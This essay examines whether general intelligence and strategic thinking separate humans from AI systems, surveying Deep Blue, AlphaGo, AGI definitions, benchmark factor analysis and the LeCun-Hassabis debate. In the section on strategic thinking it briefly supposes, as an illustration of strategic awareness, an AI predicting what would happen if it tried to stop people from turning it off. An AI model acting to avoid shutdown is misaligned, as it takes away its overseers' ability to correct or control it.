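# Whether general intelligence and strategic thinking separate humans from AI systems

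## Narrow AI, general intelligence and strategic thinking as terms

Narrow AI usually means computer systems that do only one task or a small family of related tasks. General intelligence is the ability to handle many kinds of task, including new ones. For a long time, people used these two terms to distinguish machines from humans. Machines were skilled at single tasks, sometimes highly skilled, while humans had general intelligence and could think strategically. Strategic thinking means choosing and revising goals and plans over a long period, taking into account other agents and one's whole position.

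The phrase "current narrow AI" was a fair description in the 2010s, when it meant Go programs, image classifiers and translation software that each did one job. It does not fit the leading models of 2026. The same model can write software, summarize a contract or work on a mathematics problem, depending on what the user types. General intelligence and strategic thinking may still separate humans from these models, but the old evidence for that claim, such as the fact that a chess computer can only play chess, comes from systems built for a single task.

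Newer evidence ages quickly too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, used research that appeared before December 2025. It listed mathematics problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. Within a year, AI systems had proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

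IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, by 3.5 points to 2.5. It worked by search and evaluation. The machine generated its own possible moves, the possible replies, the replies to those and so on, gave the positions at the end of each line a numerical score, and played the move that led to the best score it could force. IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's history of the project, puts the speed at 200 million positions per second. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement learning, 480 purpose-built chips did the scoring. The evaluation had 8,000 parts, and a database of master games helped the engineers set how much each part counted. Deep Blue had no neural network. It also had no use outside chess: as If Anyone Builds It's *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* points out, it could not play even checkers,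 a simpler game. (If Anyone Builds It is the online companion to a book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.)

This approach worked poorly for Go, because the number of possible games is enormous and a Go position is very hard to score. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, a program that relied on neural networks. These are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples. A "policy network" proposed moves and a "value network" estimated who was winning. Silver and colleagues trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict expert players' moves, and the program then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded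 DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, recalled in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that many experts had thought such a win was at least a decade away.

AlphaGo was a narrow system even though it had learned most of its skill, whereas engineers had built in most of Deep Blue's. Variants of AlphaGo's algorithm later played excellent chess and Atari video games, after separate training for each, so the method was much more general than any single program it produced.

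### The vocabulary of current systems

A general-purpose model is a single trained model that attempts many kinds of task on request. The most familiar type is the large language model, such as those used in ChatGPT and Claude.

Its breadth comes mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers run very large amounts of text and other data through a neural network, which predicts what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that the error would be slightly smaller. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers don't have to choose the tasks in advance. A network needs some knowledge of law, cooking and programming to predict the next line of a court ruling, a recipe or a computer program, so a single objective produces competence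 in many fields.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. People can score answers by saying which of two they prefer. A program can quickly and reliably check code that has tests or mathematics with a known answer, so these are called verifiable tasks. AlphaGo also used reinforcement learning when it played against itself, with the result of each game as the score.

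Test-time reasoning is extra computation that a model spends on a problem before it answers. The safety report illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and justified every line, claiming for one that people store sugar cubes in high cupboards. A reasoning model first checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, rejected the pencil and the candle, and correctly answered "coffee bean".

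An agent is a system that takes a series of actions toward an objective and reacts to what happens. A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, called a harness, that feeds it observations, carries out its actions and determines what it remembers. Some people call this software a scaffold, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) is a glossary written because even practitioners mix up the terms. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The model may write that it has booked a flight, but the agent has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the airline's database, which depends on the harness too. The article adds that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and harness together. So when an agent loses track of a long project,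 the fault may lie in the model or in a harness that kept the wrong notes.

### Performing a task and learning one

Carlsmith (2021) noted in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the contrast between narrow and general AI makes it too easy to conflate a system's ability to learn tasks with its ability to perform them.

Deep Blue shows that a system can perform a task well while doing little of the learning behind it. In its first match against Kasparov, in February 1996, it won the first game, but Kasparov recovered and won the match 4–2. He could adjust to a new kind of opponent between games, whereas Deep Blue relied on people for most of its learning. Before the rematch, according to IBM, its team improved the endgame databases, built a more powerful evaluation function and hired more grandmasters as advisers. A newborn child, by contrast, can do almost nothing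 at first but will soon learn a language.

Definitions of general intelligence disagree about whether it means the ability to learn new tasks or the ability to do them already. Yudkowsky, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, emphasizes learning. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. Humans also drive cars and do algebra, for which evolution did not specifically prepare them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be a machine with the same capacity to learn new domains. Other authors mean a machine that can already do whatever a human can do. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sorted the best-known definitions into "learn" and "do" and favored learning, partly because it can be measured by how quickly a system adapts to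 a new task, whereas testing performance requires an ever longer list of benchmarks. This advantage is real but smaller than it looks, since somebody still has to choose the new tasks.

The distinction between performing many tasks and being able to learn new ones matters for general-purpose models. Such a model learned much of what it can do during training, from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. If it drafts a good lease, that may be because it has seen thousands of leases. Performing well on many tasks is useful and is a form of generality, but it is weak evidence that the finished model could master something absent from its training. Likewise, failing at an unfamiliar puzzle does not show that a model is unable to draft leases.

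"Can perform" is also ambiguous, because models give different results on different attempts. Anthropic points out that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The same agent will almost always succeed at least once in ten attempts, so it can look dependable or unreliable depending on which figure someone quotes.

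### Three claims in one

The old contrast between humans and machines contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

1. Humans are general and machines are not.
2. Strategic thinking is the part that machines lack.
3. The gap is one of kind, so more of the same progress will not close it.

The claim about generality compares humans with AI systems, and people dispute both halves of the comparison. Goldfeder and colleagues, for instance, hold that humans are specialized animals who cannot see their own blind spots. Evidence about generality has to cover many tasks and distinguish performing them from learning them.

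Strategic thinking is easily confused with planning, which narrow systems have done for years. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as a planner because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that help it win. But AlphaGo models only the game, so it lacks what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, which is planning with a reasonably accurate model of the effects of gaining or keeping power. A strategically aware system could, for example, predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

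Arbital, an online encyclopedia of the 2010s, used an older term for nearly the same thing in its entry *Big-picture strategic awareness*. The term covers a system's understanding that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, and that its programmers are agents whose behavior it can predict. The entry describes the algorithms of its day as nowhere near this. Chatbots can now explain all of these facts about themselves. Carlsmith's definition also requires the system to use this knowledge when it makes plans, and a fluent answer does not show whether it does.

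Some sources support the claim that the difference is one of kind. The entry *general intelligence* starts from the closeness of humans and chimpanzees, whose brains differ in size by a factor of only about three. It supposes that the human brain has some set of factors, absent from the chimpanzee brain, that add up to a central ability to learn new domains. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a forum post, starts from a similar view and holds that a system without general intelligence is fundamentally "lesser" than any system that has it. *If Anyone Builds It* takes the softer position that generality comes in degrees and that AlphaGo's algorithms had more of it than Deep Blue's.

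One of these claims can be true while another is false. Humans might be far more general than any machine but differ from it only in degree. A model might handle thousands of kinds of task and still be unable to sustain a strategy for a month. Evidence that AI agents are poor at running a business supports the claim about strategy, but it doesn't show whether the next round of training will fix the problem.

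### Degree and kind

A difference in kind, in the strict sense, comes from a missing component or process, so improving what is already there does not close it. This sense is more useful than the looser one people often intend, which is a very large difference. It also helps to decide in advance what would count as closing the difference, because the standard tends to change. After losing to a chess computer, Kasparov said that he had seen "something similar to an artificial intellect". Critics answered that the machine had won by brute force, and chess soon lost its standing as a test of intelligence.

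Three things would support a difference of kind: someone can name the missing component, no series of small improvements leads to the ability, and the failure persists with more training.

In an example adapted from *If Anyone Builds It*, Alice and Beth have just moved to a new town. Alice memorizes the routes she needs. To reach the hardware store, she turns left on Third Street, turns left at the second light, and goes two more blocks. Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her usual trips, but she lacks a representation of how the streets connect. An internal representation that predicts what will follow from events and actions is called a world model, and Beth's map is a small one. Small improvements to Alice's method do not turn it into Beth's. With each new route, she can reach one more place, but she learns nothing about the rest of the town. With 50 destinations, she would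 need 2,450 routes to travel from every one of them to every other. If the city closes a street, she cannot work out a detour, however many routes she has memorized.

Now suppose that a neighbor, Carl, has a map with a third of the streets missing. He gets lost too, perhaps as often as Alice does, and someone who only counted wrong turns could not tell his problem from hers. But Carl gets lost less with each street he adds to the map, and he differs from Beth only in degree.

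However, people who learn enough routes begin to notice that the way to the office and the way to the grocery store cross at the same corner, and they eventually form a map without having studied one. If that happens to Alice, more of the same experience has closed the gap, and it was a mistake to call it a difference of kind. Much of the argument about language models depends on whether a model that trains on ever more text is adding routes or forming a map, and it might be doing either.

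For this reason, a failure that has persisted so far is weak evidence on its own; the training may have been too short. The evidence is much stronger when performance stays flat over a large increase in training and someone can also explain what is missing. Even then, the gap isn't necessarily permanent, since Beth can always give Alice a copy of the map. Similarly, if a model keeps no record of its earlier work, engineers can build a harness that stores notes and returns them when the model needs them.

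## How generality is defined and measured

Generality is the range of tasks that a system can perform or learn to perform. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure it, but none is generally accepted. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

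Goldfeder and colleagues sort the proposed definitions by whether they concern performing or learning, and by scope. The scope can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. A system can rank first under one definition and last under another.

### Universal intelligence

The broadest definition comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they described intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and defined a numerical measure of it.

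In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The reward replaces a stated goal, so nobody has to explain the goal in words. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count will eventually notice and change its guess.

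The formula for the universal intelligence of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that turns the history so far into a next action.
- μ is an environment. The sum (Σ) runs over every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
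- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. An irregular string of the same length usually needs a program about as long as itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity cuts it in half.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58.

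A toy version with three environments shows how much the weights matter. Its complexities and rewards are invented, and real programs would be far longer.

| Environment | K | Weight | Reward of a chess program | Reward of a simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Switching buttons each turn pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

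The chess program scores 0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.001, or about 0.04. The learner scores 0.15 + 0.05 + 0, or 0.20, five times as much, even though it never wins a game of chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, takes that action nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random.

If tasks were weighted equally, the chess program would win, with an average of 0.40 to 0.33. So the result depends on weighting tasks by Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but does not accept this weighting. The objection has force, because running a hospital would take an enormous program to describe and so would count for almost nothing next to a game with two buttons.

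Complexity also depends on the programming language. If the language had a built-in command for chess, K might be 1 and the weight 1/2, and the chess program would score higher, by about 0.54 to 0.20. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language alters complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable language. But each bit changes the weight by a factor of two, so a few bits can reverse the ranking of two agents.

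Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To establish K for an environment, someone would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all in advance. A long search can keep finding shorter descriptions, but it can't show that the latest one is the shortest. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that estimates approach the true value as computation grows without limit. They propose an approximation as the basis for a practical test.

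### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Universal intelligence counts the reward an agent collects and ignores how the agent came by its ability. The AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), considered this the main thing to get right. Developers who know the task in advance can "buy" as much skill as they like, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a chosen scope of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes:

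value of the task × skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The measure of intelligence is the average over all tasks in the scope. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training. If a fast learner understands a task after ten lessons, the next 90 don't count as experience, but all 100 count for a slow learner who needs them.

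Generalization difficulty measures how much the final solution has to differ from the simplest one that worked in training. Suppose a system has to label points on a line, and it sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the correct label is "true", but a program that stored both examples and used the label of the nearer one would succeed. Legg and Hutter reward agents for assuming that the world is simple. Chollet's example shows that this assumption can hurt performance, because the shortest summary of past data may discard information needed for later cases.

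All of these quantities depend on the length of a shortest program, as Legg and Hutter's K does, so Chollet's formula cannot be calculated exactly either. He offered it as a guide for designing tests, and his own test, ARC-AGI, consists of unfamiliar puzzles that most people can solve without special knowledge. For a fair comparison, he wanted people and machines to start from the same priors, such as the knowledge that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. The puzzles avoid language and even arrows, since people have to learn what an arrow means.

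*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles.

A common complaint about language models also concerns efficiency. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. Chollet's formula supports this only in part. It lowers a system's score for information relevant to the task, so having read a million recipes barely affects a model's score on a geometric puzzle, but having read thousands of leases greatly lowers its score for drafting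 one.

### Levels and scorecards

Neither formula can grade an actual product. Two scorecards try to do so by comparing AI systems with people.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal, separates performance from generality. Musser illustrates the distinction with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. The proposal's performance scale has five levels above "No AI". An Emerging system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A Competent system does at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. Expert and Exceptional systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles of such adults, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. *Characterizing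 AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) classifies AlphaGo as a narrow system at the Exceptional level, using that level's older name, "Virtuoso".

Morris and colleagues rate a general system at a given level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, they judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated the systems Emerging overall. Under this rule, a model that reached the median at 60 tasks out of 100 and failed completely at the other 40 would be Competent, but a model that beat every human at 45 and fell below the median at the other 55 would not.

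Rating systems by these levels requires a list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues did not supply. They wrote that unambiguous ratings would require a standardized benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, found that existing efforts still did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with human performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, includes another criticism, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. They objected that the scheme classifies systems only as narrow or general, and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many different tasks a system has mastered.

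*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its scorecard covers ten domains, with a maximum of 10 points each. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. The version of the theory described in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) has 16 broad abilities, and the scorecard leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

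| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory storage, which covers tasks such as recalling the gist of a story after a delay or continuing to apply a user's correction without a reminder. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system with 90 points and a zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

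*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescored the models with other kinds of average. The ordinary average of GPT-5's domain scores is 57%. Averaging the square roots of the scores and then squaring the result gives about 49%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, gives zero because one of the scores is zero. The right average depends on the use. Someone who wants help with calculus can ignore a bad memory, but an employer who wants a colleague for a year can't.

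Developers already work around the missing memory by giving models very long inputs or letting them search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. Whether the workarounds earn points depends partly on what is graded. Someone grading the whole agent, including a harness that stores notes, might give points that someone grading only the model would withhold.

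The scores also depend on the grader, because the framework specifies tasks but people judge the results themselves. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% figure is for a 2025 model and is not an estimate of AI's level in late 2026.

### The definitions on two axes

OpenAI's charter, which sets out the company's aims, gives the best-known economic definition of artificial general intelligence: systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

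| Definition | Perform or learn | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Perform, though a high score requires learning | Anything computable |
| Chollet | Learn | Tasks that humans can do |
| Morris and colleagues | Mostly perform | Most non-physical human tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mostly perform | Cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult |
| OpenAI's charter | Perform | Economically valuable work |
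| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learn | Anything useful, including things humans cannot do |

Some of these placements are debatable. An agent in Legg and Hutter's framework does not know which environment it has entered and loses reward while it finds out, yet Goldfeder and colleagues hold that Legg and Hutter emphasize ability over adaptability. Morris and colleagues count learning new skills among the tasks a general system must perform, and Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system retains new information.

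Systems at opposite ends of the learning axis can differ widely. For example, a tax office that handles 100 kinds of form might consider two systems. The first is an expert system with rules that engineers wrote for 80 of the forms. It processes those with 90% accuracy but cannot learn. The second can handle only five forms, but it reaches 90% accuracy on any other form after ten corrected examples.

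The expert system can process 80 of today's 100 forms and the learner can process 5, so the expert system is better by that measure. If the government replaces all 100 forms with new ones and the office supplies ten corrected examples of each, the learner can process all 100 and the expert system none.

Chollet's formula favors the learner even on the old forms. For example, a form that the expert system can process but the learner has not seen might have a value of 1. The engineers put nearly the whole solution into the expert system, so its priors might be 0.95 and its generalization difficulty 0.05, for a score of 0.9 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.05. The learner might start with priors of 0.1, gain experience of 0.3 and face a generalization difficulty of 0.6, for a score of 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.35.

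A ranking by performance can also change while the law stays the same. After 760 corrected examples, the learner can process 81 of the old forms and outperforms the expert system on them. Legg and Hutter raise a similar question about people when they ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult. Schools tend to value fast learning over knowledge, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that people call fast learners gifted more often than they call "walking encyclopedias" gifted.

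Neither axis measures whether a system can choose its own tasks, because somebody else always chooses them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that neither Chollet's definition nor definitions based on human ability tests make clear whether a system only has to do well on the tasks it is given or must also set its own goals. A perfect score on the Hendrycks scorecard would therefore be evidence about generality but would leave much of the question about strategic thinking open.

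### The general factor in people

Psychologists study generality by looking at how test scores vary together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do better than average on others, even when the tests look unrelated, such as a vocabulary test and one that involves rotating shapes in the mind. The general factor, or g, is a statistical summary of this pattern. In the three-layer model that *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes, g is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities are at the bottom.

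Factor analysis extracts g from the correlations between tests, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose the correlation is 0.56 between vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.40 between vocabulary and mental rotation, and 0.35 between arithmetic and mental rotation. If the tests share only one common factor, each test has a "loading", which is its correlation with that factor, and the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.5 for rotation fit exactly, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

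Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in its scores that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 25%, for an average of 46%. One factor can nearly always fit three positively correlated tests, so the fit proves little. Ten tests are a stricter check, because ten loadings have to reproduce 45 correlations.

The method shows that scores behave as if they had a common source, but it doesn't identify the source. It might be a single resource, such as the speed or capacity of working memory, or many tests might draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills. Abilities can also help each other grow, as when a child who reads well learns more arithmetic from the textbook. Good health and schooling also raise many scores at once. Psychologists have not settled which explanation is right.

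Chollet compares g with physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so a factor analysis of sports results would find a general factor of fitness. That factor would not show that the body has a single organ for fitness, or that a fit person could manage any physical task.

### A general factor in language models

The same method works on AI models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found that one factor accounted for 66% of the differences in scores, compared with the usual 40% to 50% for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reported 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks.

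These figures are not directly comparable. The 90% comes from principal component analysis, a related method that also counts differences peculiar to a single test and so produces higher numbers. On the three tests in the example above, it gives 63% instead of 46%. Ilić and Gignac suggest that their benchmarks were more alike than the tests in a human battery, which may have inflated the result. They also suggest that people get tired and lose concentration during long tests, which weakens the correlations between their scores.

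Even a sound figure would not show that a model has general intelligence. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size, vocabulary and running speed correlate strongly because all three increase with age. Among children who are exactly ten, most of the relation between shoe size and vocabulary disappears. Language models differ greatly in size and amount of training, much as these children differ in age. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which the capabilities of AI systems correlated highly with the amount of computation used in pretraining. If larger models are better at everything, a strong common factor will appear even if the skills inside each model are unrelated.

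A more informative study would compare models of similar size and training to see whether those better at law also tend to be better at geometry. A link between such different skills would be harder to explain by scale alone.

The common factor is useful in practice because it suggests that one good benchmark predicts most of the others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes from this factor that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Adding a tenth such test to nine others therefore adds little information about the breadth of a system's abilities.

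Factor analysis of AI models also misses any ability that every human has and every model lacks, because it works only on differences between the systems in the sample. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model in a sample did so, that test would have no variation to correlate with other tests and would drop out of the analysis. The remaining tests could still produce a very strong general factor.

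## Whether human intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, disputes that human intelligence is general, a premise that people who contrast general humans with narrow machines usually leave unexamined. On a podcast in December 2025, when he was about to leave Meta, he said that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people's belief in their own generality is "simply an illusion". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported the remarks and his public quarrel with Hassabis that followed. Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues set out the argument more fully in February 2026.

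### The case that humans are specialists

Evolution shaped humans for skills that keep a body alive in the physical world, such as walking, handling objects and making sense of a scene. These skills feel easier to people than chess or calculus, yet computers mastered chess and calculus decades ago, while LeCun pointed out in 2025 that robots still failed at things any cat can do. This reversal, called Moravec's paradox, suggests that how hard a task seems depends heavily on what human ancestors needed.

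Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two things people may mean when they call humans general. One is that an educated adult can do a great variety of things, to which they answer that the same adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The other is that humans can specialize in any task they choose. Their counterexample is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever. He represents the limit of human adaptation to chess, yet a program that plays much better is not particularly hard to write. LeCun attributes this to the huge tree of possible moves that a chess player must search, for which people have too little speed and memory. On this view, Carlsen seems good at chess only because people compare him with other people.

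The chess example shows a limit on how well humans can do something. It is weaker evidence of a limit on the range of things they can learn, since humans did not evolve to play chess and Carlsen learned it anyway. Humans may well have the unseen blind spots that Goldfeder and colleagues describe, but people have already found every blind spot anyone can cite, including chess and echolocation.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

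Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the No Free Lunch theorem, a result from the 1990s that no single learning algorithm is best for every problem.

A small example adapted from *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) shows why. Someone has to predict whether each of three successive days will be wet (W) or dry (D). There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A learning algorithm is any rule that predicts the next day's weather from the days so far. There are seven possible pasts (nothing yet, W, D, WW, WD, DW and DD) and two possible predictions after each, so there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms.

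The table compares two of them. Both predict that the first day will be dry. After that, one predicts the same weather as the day before and the other predicts the opposite.

| Actual weather | Errors of "same" | Errors of "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| DDD | 0 | 2 |
| DDW | 1 | 1 |
| DWD | 2 | 0 |
| DWW | 1 | 1 |
| WDD | 2 | 2 |
| WDW | 3 | 1 |
| WWD | 2 | 2 |
| WWW | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Each algorithm makes 12 errors in 24 predictions, as does each of the other 126. After any past, half of the remaining histories continue with a wet day and half with a dry one, so either prediction is wrong half the time. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states the general result that no method beats random guessing on average over all possible distributions of data.

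The theorem assumes that every possible world is equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects to this assumption, and notes that people often use the theorem to argue against general-purpose algorithms. Under the assumption, a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue, and nobody could learn anything from past data. In the real world, wet days tend to follow wet days, so "same as yesterday" is the better rule. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that how well an algorithm generalizes depends on how closely it is aligned with the real world.

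So every learner needs some assumption about the world, but it can be as broad as "simple patterns tend to continue", which helps in farming, medicine and chess. The theorem also cannot show that humans are narrower than some other learner, because predictions from a physicist, a chimpanzee and a coin flip would be equally accurate when averaged over all possible worlds.

Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument, which does not need the theorem. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will outperform it. Breadth does have this disadvantage, but it is smaller when tasks have something in common. A child learns to read once and can then use the skill to study law, cooking or chemistry.

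### Hassabis's reply

Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which in Legg and Hutter's sense covers every computable environment. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it is learning. He calls a system general if its architecture could, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and large AI models to be approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules and can perform any calculation that any other computer can.

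Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines. Even if brains are, they have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

A grid of nine squares, each black or white, illustrates both positions. It has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. A rule labels each pattern "yes" or "no", so there are 2⁵¹² possible rules, or about 10¹⁵⁴. A determined person could learn any of these rules by memorizing 512 answers, as Hassabis would expect. But a grid of 100 squares has about 10³⁰ patterns, and no brain could store a separate answer for each.

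But almost all the rules that humans cannot represent are arbitrary lists of answers. The rules people care about usually have short descriptions. For example, a child can learn "yes if more than half the squares are black" and apply it to a grid of any size. The fraction of all possible rules that humans can represent is therefore a poor measure of how general human intelligence is.

Hassabis's comparison has the opposite weakness, because it is too broad. A home computer from the 1980s would also be a Turing machine if it had unlimited memory, but nobody considers it generally intelligent. It could run any program, but somebody would have to write the program first.

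He makes a stronger point when he says it is amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the 747. People also wrote the programs that beat Carlsen. *If Anyone Builds It* makes a similar comparison with animals. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface, but humans have flown faster and gone deeper in metal shells they designed. Whether such feats are evidence of general intelligence depends on whether "human intelligence" means the brain alone or the brain with its tools, just as an AI agent's score depends on whether we count its harness.

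Much of this dispute is about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues grant that humans adapt extremely well, but only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Humans also design aircraft, which seems to fall outside that range unless the range is so wide that "specialized" means little. LeCun has since suggested that real intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. Humans still do well by that standard.

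### A comparison with other animals

Yudkowsky's claim that humans can learn far more kinds of things than chimpanzees avoids much of this dispute, because it allows for human limits. He accepts that people learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is simpler by an objective standard.

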